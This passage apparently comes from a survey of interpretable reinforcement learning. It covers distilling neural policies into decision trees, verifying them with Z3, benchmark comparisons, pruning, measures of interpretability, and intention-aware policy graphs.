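These results are good on tasks where a tree can match the teacher well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's trees perform poorly when a tree can't match the teacher. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are also not the smallest possible and do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. Later tree-fitting methods try to improve this trade-off.

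Size matters because a person can follow one path through a large tree without understanding the policy. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that with VIPER the rules behind any one action are always available, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Bastani and colleagues, however, intended a computer to check the tree.

### What Bastani and colleagues verified

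Their strongest proof concerns a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces without friction, and the player loses if the ball misses the paddle and reaches the bottom of the screen. Over 50 games, the network and a 31-node VIPER tree both averaged the maximum of 250 steps.

A perfect record over 50 games doesn't cover every starting position, so the researchers set out to prove that the tree never loses. Within each leaf, the tree's action is fixed and the ball and paddle move in a simple, known way, so the whole game can be written as linear conditions. The researchers used Z3, a program that searches for solutions to such conditions, to look for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and fails to return there within 40 steps. If no such ball exists, the tree can keep playing forever, because the same argument applies after each return to the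 upper half. The proof assumes a minimum vertical speed, so the ball can't hover.

Z3 found that the paddle could move back and forth and miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one test at the top of the tree, and found that making the paddle slightly longer also worked. Z3 confirmed that no failures remained after either change. Each check took less than five seconds.

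The network did not have this fault, as Bastani and colleagues mention in a footnote, but they add that they cannot know whether it has others. So the tree's failure was not evidence that the network fails, and the proof about the repaired tree does not show that the network is safe. This is not a problem if the tree replaces the network, as they intended. But if the network still controls the agent and the tree is only used to explain it, the proof applies to the tree's policy and not the network's.

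A proof about the tree applies to the network only in episodes where the two never disagree. If they disagree on 1% of steps and the errors are independent, that covers 37% of 100-step episodes. Farooq and Iqbal found by measurement, not proof, that their drone networks closely matched the safety figures of their trees.

The other properties were narrower:

- **CartPole, upright pole.** Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps from a small range of starting positions, using a linear approximation of the physics. A full episode lasts 200 steps.
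- **CartPole, stability.** A stable controller returns the pole to upright after a small push. Neither the original network nor its tree was stable, despite perfect scores. Bastani and colleagues therefore fitted a new tree to a different teacher, a controller from classical engineering, and proved this tree stable close to the upright position under a more accurate approximation.
- **Atari Pong, robustness.** For five states, they calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree would pick a different action. This took under three seconds per state. The same question about a neural network took a standard tool between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour.

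There is no proof that the 769-node tree for Atari Pong never loses, because no exact model of the game's behavior was available. Robustness only means that small changes to the inputs leave the action the same, and that action may still be bad.

### A corridor with a vanishing cue

All of these trees received inputs that contained what they needed for the next decision. In the T-maze, the cue vanishes before the junction, so a tree that sees only the current observation has to guess which way to turn. With 19 forward moves before the turn, the tree matches the policy on an average of 19.5 out of 20 decisions, a fidelity of 97.5%, but reaches the goal in only half of all episodes.

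In this example the errors don't compound, because the only mistake comes at the end. If failure has a loss of 1, then $u = 1$ and $uT\varepsilon = 1 \times 20 \times 0.025 = 0.5$, which is exactly the failure rate. The tree already meets the linear bound, so DAgger has no compounding error to remove. More rounds would add more junction states with identical inputs, half of them labelled "left" and half "right". VIPER's weighting cannot separate them either, but it would reveal the problem, because the tree's agreement falls from 97.5% to about 54% when weighted as in step 3.

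With five such corridors in a row, each with its own cue, fidelity in the states the teacher visits is still 97.5%, but the tree makes all five turns correctly in only one episode out of 32.

If the cue itself becomes an input, three leaves are enough to solve the problem:

```
Is this the junction?
├── no:  move forward
└── yes: was the cue "left"?
         ├── yes: turn left
         └── no:  turn right
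```

This tree matches every decision and always reaches the goal. It is also easy to read, but only because someone already knew that the cue mattered and recorded it. In a less familiar task, people may need the explanation to learn what matters in the first place.

The other options need less prior knowledge and are harder to read:

| Inputs to the tree | Fidelity | Episodes that reach the goal | Cost in readability |
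|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 97.5% | 50% | None, but the tree leaves out the cue |
| Current observation and cue | 100% | 100% | Little, once someone has identified the cue |
| Last 20 observations | 100% | 100% | Twenty times as many inputs |
| Current observation and hidden state | Up to 100% | Up to 100% | Tests on numbers without labels |

A window of past observations works only if it reaches back to the cue. If corridor lengths vary from 10 to 19 moves, the cue can appear at any of ten places in the window, and the tree may need a separate test for each. The number of inputs grows quickly in more complex tasks. Ross and colleagues' Mario controller used 27,152 yes-or-no features to represent the last four images, the last six actions and Mario's current condition.

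Using the hidden state as input removes the need to choose a window, because the teacher has already stored the information it uses. In the best case, a single test such as "is entry 57 above 0.12?" separates left from right. If the network spreads the cue across several entries, an ordinary tree may need many tests to approximate the boundary. In both cases, the reader still has to find out what the entries mean. The tree also doesn't show how the cue got into memory or why it stayed there. The tree can run only if the network keeps updating the hidden state at every step, so a proof about the tree's behaviour over an episode would have to cover that part of the network too.

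In return, reading the hidden state makes the tree more faithful when something unusual happens. If a researcher swaps in the hidden state from a run with the opposite cue, an agent that stores the cue there will turn the other way. The tree that reads the hidden state predicts this, but the tree that reads the true cue still predicts the original turn. The same would happen if the agent forgot the cue. The tree that reads the true cue is the most readable, but it describes what the agent should remember, which matches what the agent does remember only while its memory works.

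*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) builds trees for agents that act on beliefs. A belief gives a probability for each possible state of the world, which would be easier to read than a hidden state. In the corridor, such an agent's memory would be a statement like "the goal is on the left, with probability 1". Recurrent networks don't usually keep their memory in this form, so other methods start by grouping the hidden states into a small number of discrete states.

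## Benchmark tests of decision-tree policies

No theorem guarantees that a small tree will copy a given network well, so researchers test their trees on standard tasks. The easiest are classic control problems such as CartPole. LunarLander, in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently, has eight observed features, compared with CartPole's four. MuJoCo, a physics simulator, provides walking and running robots whose joints need continuous forces, and Atari games have the largest observations. Most papers compare the tree's return with the teacher's. This measures how well the tree performs but not how well it explains the teacher, and in several of these tests the two did not match.

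### New leaves, new tests and new inputs

VIPER's trees have one action at each leaf and one feature in each test. Other designs change both.

Liu and colleagues built trees that copy a teacher's Q-values instead of its actions. In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018), each leaf contains a linear formula for these values. The older continuous U-tree had a constant in each leaf, and according to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the formula helps the tree generalise. Suppose that in one leaf of a CartPole tree, the estimate for a push to the right is 60 + 100 × the pole's angle, and for a push to the left 60 − 100 × the angle. If the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right, the estimates are 65 and 55, so the tree pushes right. Unlike a tree that outputs only actions, this one shows the expected return and how clear the choice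 was, but the reader has to work out a formula for every action. As Yau and colleagues proved, the values still don't show which outcome the agent expects.

Coppens and colleagues (2019) copied networks into soft decision trees. An ordinary test sends a state down one branch, but a soft test sends it down both, with weights that add up to 1:

$p_{\text{right}} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$

Here $x$ is the observation, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A small change to $w$ changes the output only slightly, so the tree can learn by the same gradient methods as a network. When the inputs are pixels, a researcher can display $w$ as an image to see which parts of the screen affect a test.

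A soft tree gives every leaf some weight, so a reader can't trace its decision along a single path. Suppose the first test gives the left leaf a weight of 0.55 and the right leaf 0.45. The left leaf pushes left with probability 0.6, and the right leaf pushes right with probability 0.95. If the tree averages its leaves, it pushes right with probability 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.65. A reader who followed only the branch with the larger weight would predict a push to the left.

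Oblique trees go back to yes-or-no tests but let each test weigh several features:

$w_1 o_1 + w_2 o_2 + \dots + w_n o_n \le \tau$

In *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) fitted trees to trained agents on seven control tasks and solved all seven with shallow trees. For LunarLander, a tree of depth 2 was enough, with at most three tests and four leaves. However, each test can have eight weights and a threshold, so the tree may contain 27 numbers, while an ordinary tree of the same shape has three.

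Much of Engelhardt and colleagues' work concerned which states a tree should learn from. A good agent swings a pendulum upright quickly and holds it there, so its recorded episodes contain thousands of nearly identical states and few examples of the swing. They first tried labeling random points in and around the region the teacher visits with the teacher's actions. Some of these points are physically impossible because features can depend on each other (a pendulum's sine and cosine must belong to the same angle), and training on the teacher's actions there can make the tree worse. Their best method, ITER, works like DAgger, but each round it adds 1,000 states visited by the best tree so far instead of the latest one. The resulting trees often scored higher than their teachers.

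The INTERPRETER method, from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, keeps oblique tests readable by restricting them to differences between two features. It also replaces the pixels of Atari games with a list of objects and their coordinates, so a test might measure how far the player is above the ball. With 64 nodes, these trees matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, while trees with only single-feature tests did much worse. The 172 features of Seaquest form 14,706 pairs, so INTERPRETER first drops features that never change, which leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs.

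The same tests cast some doubt on VIPER's weighting of states. On Atari Pong, the weighted trees did no better than plain DAgger's trees of the same size. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including the trees' oblique tests and the teachers' poor Q-value estimates.

Faults are easier to find and repair when a tree's tests refer to named objects. In an INTERPRETER tree for Pong, one of the six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle where it should have used the ball's. The paddle is nearly always level with the ball, so the mistake does no harm in the original game, but it does in a modified version where the opponent stops moving after each return. Substituting the ball's height kept the tree's performance up in both versions, with no retraining. In Seaquest, the game gives no points for each rescued diver, and the agent rarely brought any to the surface. Adding one line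 at the top of the program raised the share of runs in which it saved a diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

These edits repair the tree but do not change the network. The Pong tree suggests that its teacher network may also rely on the opponent's paddle, but confirming this would require testing the network itself against the motionless opponent.

Even a tree with perfect fidelity can obscure a simple rule. The INTERPRETER paper also used a tree to copy a human expert's method for fertilising maize in a simulator, which was to apply three doses, 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The tree's actions matched the expert's every time, and an agricultural researcher confirmed that the features it used made sense. But its five tests use quantities such as "nitrogen minus days since planting", which make it hard to see that the rule consists of three dates.

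### How close the trees come

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fitted trees of up to 1,024 leaves to ten publicly available agents. Nine of the results were:

| Task | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 ± 59 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −86 ± 44 | −84 ± 25 |
| MountainCar | −102 ± 11 | −101 ± 10 |
| Pendulum | −207 ± 212 | −174 ± 107 |
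| LunarLander | 233 ± 58 | 149 ± 34 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 236 ± 96 | 262 ± 64 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 ± 356 | 8,898 ± 124 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 3,917 ± 401 |

The trees nearly matched the teacher's return on most of the small tasks but earned only 56% of it on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2d, a walking robot. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on the number of leaves is the likely cause.

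The HalfCheetah figure looks different next to VIPER's. VIPER's tree earned 96% of its teacher's return. Ringer and Tokic's tree earned about 1,000 points more than VIPER's, but its teacher was more than twice as good. If the two versions of the task are comparable, the trees got better and the gap still widened, because the networks improved faster. A percentage of the teacher's return therefore depends heavily on the choice of teacher. (INTERPRETER's much smaller trees reportedly matched a HalfCheetah teacher from the same public collection, though they failed on Walker2d. Since Ringer and Tokic built on that method, the disagreement is puzzling.)

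In LunarLander the tree scored 84 points more than its teacher. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. The higher score makes the tree a better controller, but it also suggests that the tree explains the teacher poorly, since an exact copy would have scored about 149. Ringer and Tokic report returns but not fidelity, which is how often the two agents chose the same action.

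### Pruning by visit count

Nobody can read 1,024 leaves at a sitting, so Ringer and Tokic cut the trees down. Two of their methods are standard. One limits the tree's depth, and the other stops splitting a node once nearly all the training examples in it share an action. Their own method uses the number of times the agent visits each node:

1. Run the tree and count the visits to every node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
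3. Run the smaller tree. If its return stays above a floor, keep the cut. If not, halve the batch and try each half.
4. Merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which doesn't change the policy, and start again.

When no new cut succeeds, the method retries the ones it rejected earlier. The floor for round $i$ is

$R_{\min,i} = \min\big(\max(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_{\text{base}} - \Delta\big)$

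where $R_{i-1}$ is the return after the previous cut, $R_{\text{base}}$ the return of the original tree, $\Delta$ the largest drop allowed in one round, and $\Phi$ the lowest return allowed at all. Suppose the original tree earns 500, $\Delta$ is 25 and $\Phi$ is 400. The first cut must leave at least 475. If it leaves 480, the second may go down to 455, so small losses can add up until the return reaches 400.

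Visit counts alone would be a poor guide to which leaves to prune. For example, when the T-maze tree receives the cue as an input and the corridor takes 19 forward moves, the leaf for moving forward gets 19 visits per episode, and the two leaves for turning get half a visit each on average. Pruning by visits would remove a turning leaf first, and the agent would then always turn the same way and fail half the time. The check on the return in step 3 prevents this.

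On LunarLanderContinuous, a version of the task with finer control of the engines, pruning produced these trees among others:

| Leaves | Return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

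The tree with 32 leaves did better than one almost four times its size. Pruning may have removed branches that fitted chance patterns in the training data, which is how Ringer and Tokic explain similar gains elsewhere. Luck probably played a part too, since the returns vary widely and removing a single leaf lowered the average from 206 to 168. The best-scoring tree in a long series will tend to be one that had a lucky test, so it needs to be tested again. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) do this in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, running each selected policy for 100 new episodes.

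Pruning cut the CartPole tree to six leaves with no loss of performance. The original tree was large mainly because the limit allowed it to be, so its size is a poor measure of how complicated the task or the teacher is.

### From SILVER to ReShap

Another line of work starts with the features that matter to the network. It measures them with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a result among the members of a team. Here the team members are the $n$ features of a state, and the result is the policy's output:

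$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$

$N$ is the full set of features, and $v(C)$ is the policy's average output when only the features in $C$ are known. The formula averages the difference that feature $i$ makes over every order in which the features could become known.

Suppose a CartPole policy pushes right with probability 0.5 if nothing is known, 0.7 if only the pole's angle is known, 0.6 if only its turning speed is known, and 0.9 if both are known. The angle adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25. The turning speed's Shapley value is 0.15, and the two values add up to the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9. When there are many features, there are too many subsets to check, so the usual method, SHAP, samples them, as Saulières explains.

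SILVER, by Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), uses Shapley values to choose training data for a readable policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) describes how it works. SILVER lists the Shapley values of each state, groups the lists into one cluster per action, and looks for states whose lists lie halfway between two clusters. It then fits a linear formula to these boundary states. The method does well on simple tasks with two actions. With more actions, a state can lie near several clusters at once, and its position no longer shows which action the network would choose.

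Qian and Zhao solved this by using the network to label each boundary state, and they fitted trees as well as formulas. But MsPacman's nine actions form 36 pairs, and the method finds one boundary state per pair, so each surrogate learned from only 36 states.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) nominally extends SILVER but drops the boundary states that made SILVER distinctive. It fits its surrogates to all the states the network visits in 1,000 episodes, so its tree comes from ordinary behaviour cloning. ReShap still calculates Shapley values, but only to describe how the network uses each feature, and they don't affect the tree.

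Its trees nonetheless did well in two Atari games. In MsPacman, they almost exactly matched the returns of agents trained with DQN and PPO, two standard algorithms. In RoadRunner, they earned 98.9% of the return with DQN and 102.7% with PPO. Agents trained with a third algorithm, A2C, repeated a single action throughout both games, so those tests are uninformative because any surrogate could match them. In LunarLander, the trees earned 82% of the return with PPO, 55% with A2C and 46% with DQN.

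The DQN result shows that a surrogate with higher fidelity can have a lower return. The tree chose the same action as its teacher in 78% of states but achieved only 46% of the teacher's return. Logistic regression, which calculates a probability for each action from weighted sums of the features, matched the teacher in 73% of states but achieved 198% of its return. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure, which makes sense for choosing a controller. However, neither surrogate is satisfactory for explaining this agent, since one performs much worse than the teacher and the other about twice as well.

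The Atari trees are also less readable than they look, because the method compresses each screen into 16 unnamed numbers. One path in the MsPacman tree requires feature 13 to be above 0.81, feature 7 to be at most 1.97 and feature 11 to be at most 20.08, and then takes action 7. The path is short, but its tests aren't stated in terms of ghosts or pellets. Qian and colleagues used a language model to describe the trees in words. The INTERPRETER paper warns that in other methods that do this, the language model may rely on prior knowledge of the game instead of on the policy.

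### Trees trained on the task itself

Imitating a teacher can limit a small tree's performance. If the teacher's policy is too complicated for the tree, the tree may use its few tests on decisions that hardly affect the reward. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, call this the imitation gap and recommend optimising the tree directly for the task's reward.

That is hard with the usual training methods, which adjust a policy in small steps and keep the changes that raise the return, because a slight shift in a tree's threshold usually leaves every action the same. Silva and colleagues' differentiable trees solve this by using soft tests during training and replacing them with hard ones at the end. The replacement can change the policy, as with the soft tree above, which pushed right when its leaves were averaged but would push left if only its likelier branch were followed.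 SYMPOL, which Marton and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the tests hard throughout training and uses a smooth approximation only to calculate the updates, so the finished tree needs no conversion.

Topin and colleagues (2021) changed the decision problem instead. In their iterative bounding MDP, the agent starts each decision with only a range of possible values for each feature. It can either take a real action or, for a small penalty, narrow a range with a test, such as whether the pole's angle is above zero. If the agent's choices depend only on these ranges, its policy is a decision tree whose leaves are the real actions. A researcher can train a neural network on this problem and then extract the tree exactly. However, Xiong and colleagues note that the quality of the training limits the quality of the tree, and the INTERPRETER paper describes the published tests as small toy problems.

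SPOT uses mathematical optimisation to search for a good tree of a fixed size. It needs a complete model of the task, including every state, transition probability and reward. It starts with a random policy, calculates the value of each state, searches for the tree whose actions are best according to those values, and repeats. Each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables, such as the one for which feature a node tests, must be whole numbers. Because all states share the same tree, SPOT searches only over the variables that describe it, and once these are fixed it can work out each state's action separately.

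Xiong and colleagues compared SPOT with Vos and Verwer's 2023 method for finding optimal trees. Each method had an hour on nine tasks with 256 to 7,958 states, using trees of depth 3. SPOT did better on five tasks and worse on four. A version of SPOT that started from the result of a five-minute run of the older method also did better on five, with one tie. A large percentage gain can be small in absolute terms. A reported improvement of 506% on one communication protocol is a rise in normalised return from 0.0005 to 0.0029, while on another protocol the return rose from 0.05 to 0.64.

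The proof that SPOT finds the best policy assumes that a tree of the chosen size can represent one. In the experiments, each search also stopped after five minutes and kept the best tree it had found, which may not have been the best possible.

One of the nine tasks is a five-by-five grid in which a tiger hunts an antelope that moves at random. SPOT's tree covers all 625 states with eight leaves. Some of its rules are easy to follow, such as moving horizontally toward the antelope when it is near the left wall and the tiger is far away. Xiong and colleagues describe other rules as cornering the antelope or blocking its escape. The tree specifies only the tiger's next move, so these descriptions are hypotheses about where the moves lead, based on the reader's knowledge of hunting and walls.

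### Replacing the network or explaining it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that when the stakes are high, people should use models that are readable by design instead of explaining black-box models. An explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong about some cases, which the user can't easily identify. Rudin also rejects the assumption that readable models must perform worse. Engelhardt and colleagues apply her argument to reinforcement learning, and their shallow trees support it for small control problems.

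Replacing the network with a tree loses more return on harder tasks. On Walker2d, using Ringer and Tokic's tree would lose more than half of the network's return. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how serious a failure would be and on whether anyone can check the network in some other way.

Another reply to Rudin, which doesn't depend on performance, is that many networks will stay in use, and a directly trained tree explains a different agent. Two policies can earn the same return by different means. The Pong trees before and after the repair both beat the ordinary opponent, but one of them partly follows the opponent's paddle. So someone who wants to know why a network made a mistake learns little from a tree trained separately on the same task.

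Whether a tree must be faithful to the network it was fitted to depends on which model controls the agent. Engelhardt and colleagues fitted their trees to networks but point out that the trees can run without them, in which case fidelity no longer matters. If the network keeps control, a tree that outscores it should arouse suspicion about its fidelity.

### Whether a smaller tree is easier to understand

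Papers on tree policies commonly count nodes or leaves and treat a lower number as more interpretable. Kohler and colleagues object that this confuses working out one action with understanding the whole policy. Pruning a balanced tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 makes the whole tree 32 times smaller, but it only halves the work of predicting the next action, from ten tests to five.

Kohler and colleagues measure the two jobs separately, without human subjects. They measure the first by timing how long a computer takes to run the policy for one step, and the second by counting the bytes in the policy's code. Both figures depend on the software. In the INTERPRETER experiments, for instance, trees with 64 tests took 79 microseconds per decision as plain Python programs and 236 microseconds in a standard library. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy into plain Python, writing out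 each operation in order. When they skipped this step, policies of the same kind got nearly the same scores regardless of size.

The benchmark tests covered about 40,000 policies on 16 tasks. Trees were simpler than small networks when measured by running time, but a network could be simpler than a tree when measured by code size. The type of policy with the best balance between simplicity and return varied by task. It was a small network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong. None of the policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 features.

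Kohler and colleagues consider the measures sound because they lead to similar conclusions as earlier user studies. But agreement about which kinds of model are generally easier doesn't show that the measures can rank two particular trees. People and processors also find different things difficult. One of the paper's examples is a policy for MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The policy calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

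```
push left:   0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
do nothing: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
push right: −0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity + 0.054
```

At a position of −0.5, the policy pushes the car left if its velocity is −0.01 and right if it is 0.01. At least near that position, the policy is roughly to push the way the car is already moving, which a decision tree could express with one test. A processor can do the six multiplications almost instantly, but few people would see that rule in the formulas.

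Leaf count has a similar weakness, because it ignores what the tests contain:

| Tree | Leaves | Numbers in the tests | What the tests use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (Vos and Verwer) | 4 | 3 | The pole's angle and turning speed |
| LunarLander, oblique (Engelhardt and colleagues) | Up to 4 | Up to 27 | Weighted sums of up to eight features |
| Tiger and antelope (Xiong and colleagues) | 8 | Up to 7 | Positions on a grid |
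| LunarLanderContinuous, pruned (Ringer and Tokic) | 32 | 31 | The craft's position, motion, angle and leg contacts |

The CartPole tree and the oblique LunarLander tree are equally simple by leaf count, though the second may contain nine times as many numbers. The tiger's tree has more leaves than the oblique tree but is surely easier to follow. Leaf count works better for comparing versions of one tree that use the same kind of test, which is how Ringer and Tokic use it. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features might be more readable than a smaller one, and that only studies with people can show which measures track understanding.

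### Benchmarks that need no memory

Hardly any of these tasks require the agent to remember anything. The Pendulum, Acrobot, LunarLander and MuJoCo tasks include velocities among the features, as CartPole does. SPOT's tasks give the tree the complete state. A single Atari screen doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so INTERPRETER's trees also receive earlier positions, and ReShap's networks receive four frames at once. The fertiliser task gives the number of days since planting. In every case the researchers decided beforehand which part of the past would matter and made it an input, just as someone had to supply the cue to the T-maze tree.

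In Seaquest, the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The INTERPRETER paper points out that a tree cannot respond to the oxygen level if the list of objects omits the gauge. An agent with memory could estimate the level by counting the steps since it last surfaced, but a tree that receives only the current objects cannot count steps, however many leaves it has.

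## Trees and graphs that describe where an agent is heading

An ordinary decision tree doesn't show what follows from each action. Several methods produce trees or graphs whose branches or links represent what happens over time, so they can show the agent's next several actions or the outcome it usually reaches. Most of these methods use recordings of the agent's behaviour, which limits what they can reveal about its goals.

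### Trees of predicted futures

Each node in the trees of Mern and colleagues is an action, rather than a test as in an ordinary decision tree. The root is the action the agent will take now, its branches lead to the actions the agent may take next, and each path down the tree is one possible course of action. Each tree covers only the futures that can follow from one starting state.

Building one requires a simulator of the task and a policy that gives each action a score or a probability:

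1. Make many copies of the current state and apply the policy's chosen action to all of them.
2. Advance each copy by one step in the simulator. Chance events make the copies diverge.
3. Find the action the policy would take in each new state, and group the copies by action.
4. Repeat for each group until the episodes end, the tree reaches its depth limit or the group becomes too small.

To keep the tree narrow, step 3 first tries a single group, which gives every copy the most common action. If this differs too much from the policy's choices, the method tries two groups, then three, up to a limit. It puts copies whose preferred action has no group into the group that fits them best. For example, if 700 of 1,000 copies would go left, 250 would go right and 50 would wait, a tree with two groups shows only left and right, although the agent would wait in 5% of these futures.

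Each node also shows the probability of reaching it, the expected return and some of the states that lead there.

Mern and colleagues tested the trees by having the original policy choose, at each step, the best of the actions that the tree offered. In a grid world with traps, where moves succeeded 90% of the time, this restricted agent did 4.4% worse than the original. With no chance events, it did no worse. In another test, the agent had to decide the order in which to start vaccination programmes in different cities during an epidemic. The trees lost 1.6% of the original policy's score, while LIME, a common method that fits a simple linear formula around one input, lost 23%.

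These results show that the trees do little harm to the agent's performance. They don't show how often the unrestricted network follows a predicted path, or whether a branch with a stated probability of 30% occurs 30% of the time. The agent always stays on the tree only because the tree limits its choices.

The method also shows little about rare futures. In the standard grid-world settings, it stops extending any group with fewer than 250 of the 1,000 copies, so it doesn't follow any course of action with a probability below about 25%. This is acceptable for showing what usually happens, but much less so for finding an unlikely accident.

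The vaccination tree was useful because it showed that the policy favoured cities with more people still susceptible, rather than starting with the most heavily infected ones. Mern and colleagues explain that this gives the vaccine time to take effect. The tree contains the order of the cities and their condition at each step, but the purpose of that order is people's interpretation.

### Maps built from recordings

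*TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) needs only recorded states, actions and rewards in their original order, without a simulator or access to the policy. From these it calculates the discounted reward that followed each step, which estimates the state's value, and the change in the state from that step to the next.

An ordinary tree surrogate chooses splits that separate the agent's actions. TripleTree chooses splits that make each group of states alike in action, value and movement together. It gives each possible split the score

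$G = \theta_A \frac{G_A}{I_A} + \theta_V \frac{G_V}{I_V} + \theta_D \frac{G_D}{I_D}$

where $I_A$, $I_V$ and $I_D$ measure how varied the actions, values and movements are before any split, $G_A$, $G_V$ and $G_D$ are the reductions that the split achieves, and the weights $\theta$ set the importance of each. Suppose one split removes 40% of the variation in actions and 10% of the variation in each of the others, while another removes 30% of the variation in value and nothing else. With equal weights of one third, the first scores 0.2 and the second 0.1. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which Bewley and Lawry found to be a good compromise in one task, the second wins by 0.18 to 0.16.

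Each leaf then holds a typical action, value and movement. TripleTree counts how often the agent goes from each leaf to each other leaf and measures how long this takes. The counts turn the tree into a map on which a standard route-finding algorithm can search for the most probable route from one region to another. For example, a route with three transitions of probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. If the algorithm finds no route, the recordings contain no chain of transitions between the two regions.

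In a simple driving task on a straight road with a wall at each end, one map contained an isolated region in which the car accelerated toward a wall. A crash was already unavoidable there, and the agent earned reward for speed until it happened, so accelerating made sense even though it looks like a fault if one sees only the action.

Bewley and Lawry also studied a LunarLander agent that had the highest score in a public collection. They grew a tree with 450 leaves from 100,000 recorded steps. Although the task is symmetrical, the agent behaved differently on each side. When it approached from the right, it took a wider path, sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground. It also overshot when it corrected a tilt to one side but not to the other. This kind of fault could easily be missed in a list of rules for single actions, because it only becomes visible over many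 steps.

The simulated routes need some caution because the agent may never have taken them. Suppose an agent crosses a region from left to right in half of its visits and from right to left in the other half. The counts give each exit a probability of 0.5, regardless of where the agent entered. The map therefore allows a route that enters from the left and turns back, which the agent never takes. Splitting the region by direction of travel would fix this, but the tree will include that split only if it scores well enough.

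Topin and Veloso's abstract policy graphs (2019) also group states and link the groups. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how Topin and Veloso use a measure of feature importance to merge many states into one abstract state. The size of the explanation grew linearly while the number of states grew exponentially, which is encouraging for large problems. However, the evaluation was purely computational, so it did not test whether people understand the graphs.

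### Intentions as probabilities

None of these maps includes a goal. *Intention-aware policy graphs* adds goals that the observer proposes. The method starts with an ordinary policy graph. Its nodes describe states in terms that a person chose, such as "holding soup", and its links record how often each action and next state followed. The observer then defines a "desire" as a set of states and an action to take in them. In Overcooked, a game where two agents cook and deliver onion soup, the desire to serve consists of standing at the service counter with soup and handing it over.

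The intention to fulfil desire $d$ from state $s$ is the probability that the agent will do so:

$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\, P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } p)$

The sum covers every path $p$ from $s$ to a state where the agent can fulfil the desire, and $a_d$ is the action that fulfils it. Suppose the agent goes from its present state to the counter 80% of the time, and otherwise wanders off and never serves. At the counter, it serves with probability 0.9. Its intention to serve is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

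The observer also sets a threshold below which the method attributes no intention. A lower threshold lets the method explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the explanations will be wrong. In one Overcooked state, the intention to serve was 0.82. To explain how the agent would serve the soup, the method produced a plan to pick it up, step right, face down toward the counter and hand it over.

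A proposed desire may also not match what an agent does. In a kitchen that rewards a division of labour, one trained agent often did the cooking but never served soup when it had the chance. Another agent in the same kitchen never reached a state where it could fulfil any of the proposed desires. The researchers call its behaviour unexplainable, which here means that their list of desires didn't fit it.

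However, a high value shows only that the outcome is likely. If a conveyor belt carried every agent to the junction of a T-maze, even an agent that acted at random would have an intention of 1 to reach the junction. A side effect can score as highly. If the patient usually dies after the robot surgeon operates, and the observer lists the death as a desire, the method will attribute an intention to kill to the robot. The test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* avoids this mistake, but it can't be calculated from the counts in a policy graph. The graph's designers acknowledge that counterfactual questions of this kind need a causal model.

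A partial remedy would be to compare each value with that of an agent acting at random in the same environment. On the conveyor belt, the difference would be zero. This would separate outcomes that depend on the policy from those that happen anyway, but would not remove side effects.

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public dataset. They described the car's state with 11 features, such as its speed and whether a pedestrian was ahead. They proposed safe desires, such as stopping or braking for pedestrians at a crosswalk, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring pedestrians at medium or high speed.

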